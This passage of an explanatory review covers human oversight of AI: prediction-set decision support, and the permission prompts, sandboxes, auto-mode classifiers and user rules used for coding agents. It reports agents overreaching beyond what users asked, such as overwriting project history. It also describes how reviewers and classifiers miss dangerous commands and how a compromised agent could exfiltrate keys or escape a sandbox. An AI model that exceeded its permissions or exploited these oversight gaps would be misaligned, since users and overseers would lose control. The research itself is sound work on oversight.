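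People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. People using the strict version were more accurate than those using the lenient one at every competitive value of α, even though a strict user cannot be right when the set omits the answer.

The reason is probably that sets containing the right answer are much more common than sets that miss it. Take 1,000 cases from the earlier example, in which 900 sets contain the answer and people choose correctly in 765. Suppose that overruling the set lets people get 30 of the other 100 cases right, but also leads them to abandon the right answer in 5% of the 765. They gain 30 right answers and lose about 38, so overruling helps only people who are very good at telling which sets contain the answer.

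Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found similar evidence in the lenient version, where people more often answered wrongly when the set contained the right answer than answered correctly when it didn't. This count exaggerates the harm from overruling the set, because it includes people who picked a wrong answer from within the set, which the strict version would not prevent. The direct comparison of accuracy doesn't have this problem.

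They also question the habit of fixing coverage at 90% or 95%. With 120 calibration images, there are only 120 possible thresholds, so they searched for the one that made people most accurate. The search assumes that someone who finds the right answer in a large set would also have found it in a smaller set that still contained it. One answer then gives information about many thresholds, which makes the search much faster. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, because a person can see a photo for the first time only once. On average, though, people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, except when the images were very easy.

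The main objection is that a strict system sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. A doctor may recognise melanoma but be unable to select it because the set contains only eczema and psoriasis. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show how to keep its frequency below a chosen limit. Their method relies on an assumption about people's choices that nobody can verify. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A hospital may reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors make fewer mistakes that they would have avoided on their own.

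The case for the strict version also depends on exchangeability. In Zhang's experiment, the top-ten list contained the right label for only 20% of the second group of hard, unfamiliar images. People restricted to the list could have got at most 20% right. Because they could choose other labels, they got 30% right with the list, compared with 52% without it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their design to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, but such systems need correct sensor readings, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

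The strict version therefore makes most sense where the model is better than the people using it and new cases resemble the calibration data. Online photo sorting meets both conditions. In a clinic, the freedom to overrule the model matters more, because a doctor who has examined the patient often knows something the model doesn't. The clinic could record each time a doctor overrules the model and later check how often the doctor was right, to get the numbers for the calculation above.

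Newer work explores both directions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extended the strict design to a series of decisions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game, with an AI narrowing the actions they could take. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) instead uses the person's feedback to build the set. It aims to have the AI add answers the person missed without removing right answers the person already had.

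### Equal coverage and unequal help

Prediction sets can meet their coverage target on average while covering some groups less often. A common remedy is to calibrate separately for each group so that all have the same coverage. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that this made the benefits of the sets more unequal between groups. They recruited 600 people to identify occupations from photos, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some participants had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of set, including ordinary conformal sets and sets with equalised coverage.

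The table compares these two kinds. "Benefit" means the factor by which a set multiplied the odds of a right answer. The last column shows the benefit for the most-helped group divided by the benefit for the least-helped group, so a value of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Sets | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
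| Photos, by age | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equalised | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equalised | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Equalised | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

The model was less accurate for some groups, such as older people in the photos. It needed longer sets of answers to reach 90% coverage for them, and longer sets are less useful. With equalised coverage, participants' odds of identifying a younger person's occupation were 37% higher than without help. For older people, the odds were 9% lower, though not statistically significantly so. The groups in the photo task were small and several of its individual results are uncertain, but the ratio moved in the same direction in all three tasks.

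Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the size of the sets instead. In their experiment, differences in benefit between groups were much more closely related to differences in set size than to differences in coverage. But participants could choose answers outside the set, which limited the harm when a set omitted the right one. In a system that forces users to choose from the set, equal set sizes could leave the group with harder cases with lower coverage, and every omitted right answer would cause an error. A hospital using such a system would need to test both policies on its own patients and compare the final diagnoses for each group.

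## AI agents that ask for permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools, such as by editing files, running commands or operating websites. Many agents ask the user before they do something risky. Users approve nearly all of these requests, and careful users would too, because most are harmless. But in a test where the AI company Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command among the requests, 86% of people approved it. Developers are now trying ways to make decisions without these requests, and each leaves the user with a different job.

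### What a sandbox enforces

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area whose limits the operating system enforces. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two limits. Commands can change files only inside the current working folder, and they can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. Both limits are needed because a compromised agent could send the user's secret keys to a stranger if it had open network access, or tamper with the system and get out of the sandbox if it could change any file.

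The file limit is a specification much like the warehouse robot's. If "outside" means that a command changes a file outside the folder, the rule is G ¬outside, where G means "always". Some tasks need exceptions, such as installing a program elsewhere on the computer. The agent then asks the user, and the rule becomes

G(outside → approved)

If the user clicks "allow", the agent can delete the user's photos without breaking this rule, even when the operating system enforces it perfectly. Each approval leaves one decision to a person instead of the enforced rule, as when the warehouse supervisor lets the robot cut across the zone.

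The software that enforces an agent's permissions has usually not been proved correct. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control what an agent may do. Eleven based their permission rules on formal methods, but none included a proof that the enforcement software was correct.

### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% and puts the number of such decisions at "dozens or hundreds" a day, without giving an average.

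Many users also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

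People give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

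Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Frequent interruptions are therefore weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous command. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

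### What an approval rate can show

If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses three times as many requests as necessary, and may still approve the harmful one. To judge how careful users are, researchers need to know how often users approve harmful requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 requests a day and that one of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, is harmful. The user reads fewer requests as the day goes on. If they read the harmful one, they have an 80% chance of recognising it.

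| Requests | Share the user reads | Chance of catching the harmful request if it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90% | 72% |
| 21–40 | 60% | 48% |
| 41–60 | 30% | 24% |
| 61–80 | 15% | 12% |
| 81–100 | 5% | 4% |

On average, the user catches the harmful request 32% of the time, so it gets through on about two days in three. If they never refuse a harmless request, they approve 99.7% of all requests. This rate hardly distinguishes them from a perfect reviewer, who would approve 99%, or from someone who read nothing and approved 100%.

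Suppose a wider sandbox lets 84 of the harmless actions run without a prompt. The other 16 requests all come before the user tires, and the user's chance of catching the harmful one rises to 72%, assuming it still triggers a prompt. If the wider sandbox sometimes lets the harmful action run without one, the change is an improvement only if that happens less than 56% of the time.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar result in a simulation with 125 actions, most of them risky. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds its capacity, then becomes less reliable with each further request. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. As Turan points out, this follows from the assumption that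 reviewers tire, and the simulated fatigue is not fitted to real people.

### When one request is dangerous

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. According to Anthropic, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

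Fatigue, the apparent cause of the decline, explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five commands in six. Cutting the number of prompts helps most when people read the first ones carefully. With reviewers like these, it would raise the catch rate to about 17% at best, far below the 72% in the invented example.

Planting a known danger is a much better test of oversight than counting approvals, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the beginning, in which case the decline overstates the effect of fatigue. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so outsiders can't calculate their sensitivity (d′).

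Research on older security warnings found similar behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Other studies found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly (habituation) and that a warning's design affects how they respond. An agent's requests are harder to judge than a phone app's because an app requests a fixed resource, while an agent may put together a new command each time. The user then has to work out what the command does and whether the task needs it.

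The wording of permission prompts often doesn't help users judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and linked 80 of them to users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

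Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in such surveys, but their answers suggest that they try to save attention for what matters, since about 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely.

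### Mistakes that never trigger a request

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the job wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task and visibly failed the automatic checks on another. On the remaining task it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

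Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Seeing the results of their first three solutions between rounds may have made them more careful, but practice could also explain the improvement. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so time was a better indicator of a missed defect than confidence. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

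A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. If the effect is real, a supervisor whose agent is nearly always right will seldom be alert enough to notice an error.

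People who supervise an agent can become more cautious without noticing more manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, largely because they stopped the task if the agent did something unexpected. But in 66% of their answers, they reported not noticing the manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions as a result.

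### What each remedy leaves to the user

| Remedy | What the user still has to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider sandbox | Set the limits and judge the remaining exceptions | Somebody must configure it for new tools |
| Automatic screening | Deal with actions that the software blocks | Some harmful actions run without anyone seeing them |
| Plan approval | Judge the task before it starts | The plan may not describe every action |
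| Undo | Notice the harm in time | Some actions are irreversible |
| Rules in plain language | Decide in advance about whole kinds of action | One rule may not suit every case |

The argument for wider sandboxes is the simplest, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. That figure measures convenience. A safety comparison would also need to count harmful actions taken inside the sandbox, since an agent confined to a project folder can still ruin the project.

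Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic concedes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that even Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures, some involving network routes that the rules allowed.

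A mistake in the limits may then go unnoticed, because people relax once they believe that a sandbox protects them, much as a forklift driver might stop looking out for a verified robot. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention there.

### Automatic screening

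Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing permission prompts with software. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the current project without asking. A separate AI classifier reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

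Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode on every plan in newer versions.

In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If people like them had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

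Auto mode did less well on actions that agents had actually attempted. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

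Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. In its later comparison of real sessions, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions that its safety systems had flagged contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

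In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for often making users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

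By Bainbridge's reasoning, automatic screening also gives users less practice, so they may be poorly prepared when the software gets stuck and asks them to decide.

### Plans and undo

People seem to review plans more closely than single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan also describes the task at a level that users can compare with what they wanted. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

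Approving a plan also leaves open how the agent will carry it out. Someone might approve "Remove unused files" but object on seeing the list of files. One answer is to add checkpoints during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred these to a single confirmation at the end. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers combined setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

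If users can undo an agent's actions, the agent doesn't always have to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo them afterwards. Prompts could then be rare, because the agent would ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 100 actions a day would need to ask about once a day.

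That estimate comes from Claude's own ratings of the actions, and a wrong rating could let an irreversible action run without a prompt. Undo also helps only if users notice the damage. The participants who confidently handed over defective code in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues would have had no reason to undo anything.

### Rules in plain language

Users could also decide in advance by setting a rule for each kind of consequence. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the 10 actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third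 group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Result | Approve every action | Automatic screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

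The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32, after adjustment). This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. "Allow" rules accounted for only 15 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead.

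It is unclear why they approved so much. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. The results for automatic screening are evidence against fatigue as a simple explanation, because people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 were no stricter about overreach. However, a session this short may not tire anyone.

Overreach is also not always harmful. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. They were more careful with private messages, but 35% still let the assistant read them. In the group with rules, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, although "never" would have blocked all such overreach without stopping anything they had requested. They could not know this when they set the rule. Yan suggests showing people typical actions that a rule would cover,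 much as PICK shows examples of what a formula allows.

Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their descriptions, and found that a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The experiment itself used categories that Yan had checked by hand, so its weak results don't include the effect of these errors.

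Narrower rules may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that limits "always allow" to a stated boundary, such as one project folder. Someone who clicks without reading then gives access to that folder instead of the whole computer. Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, they granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, but each permission covered much less.
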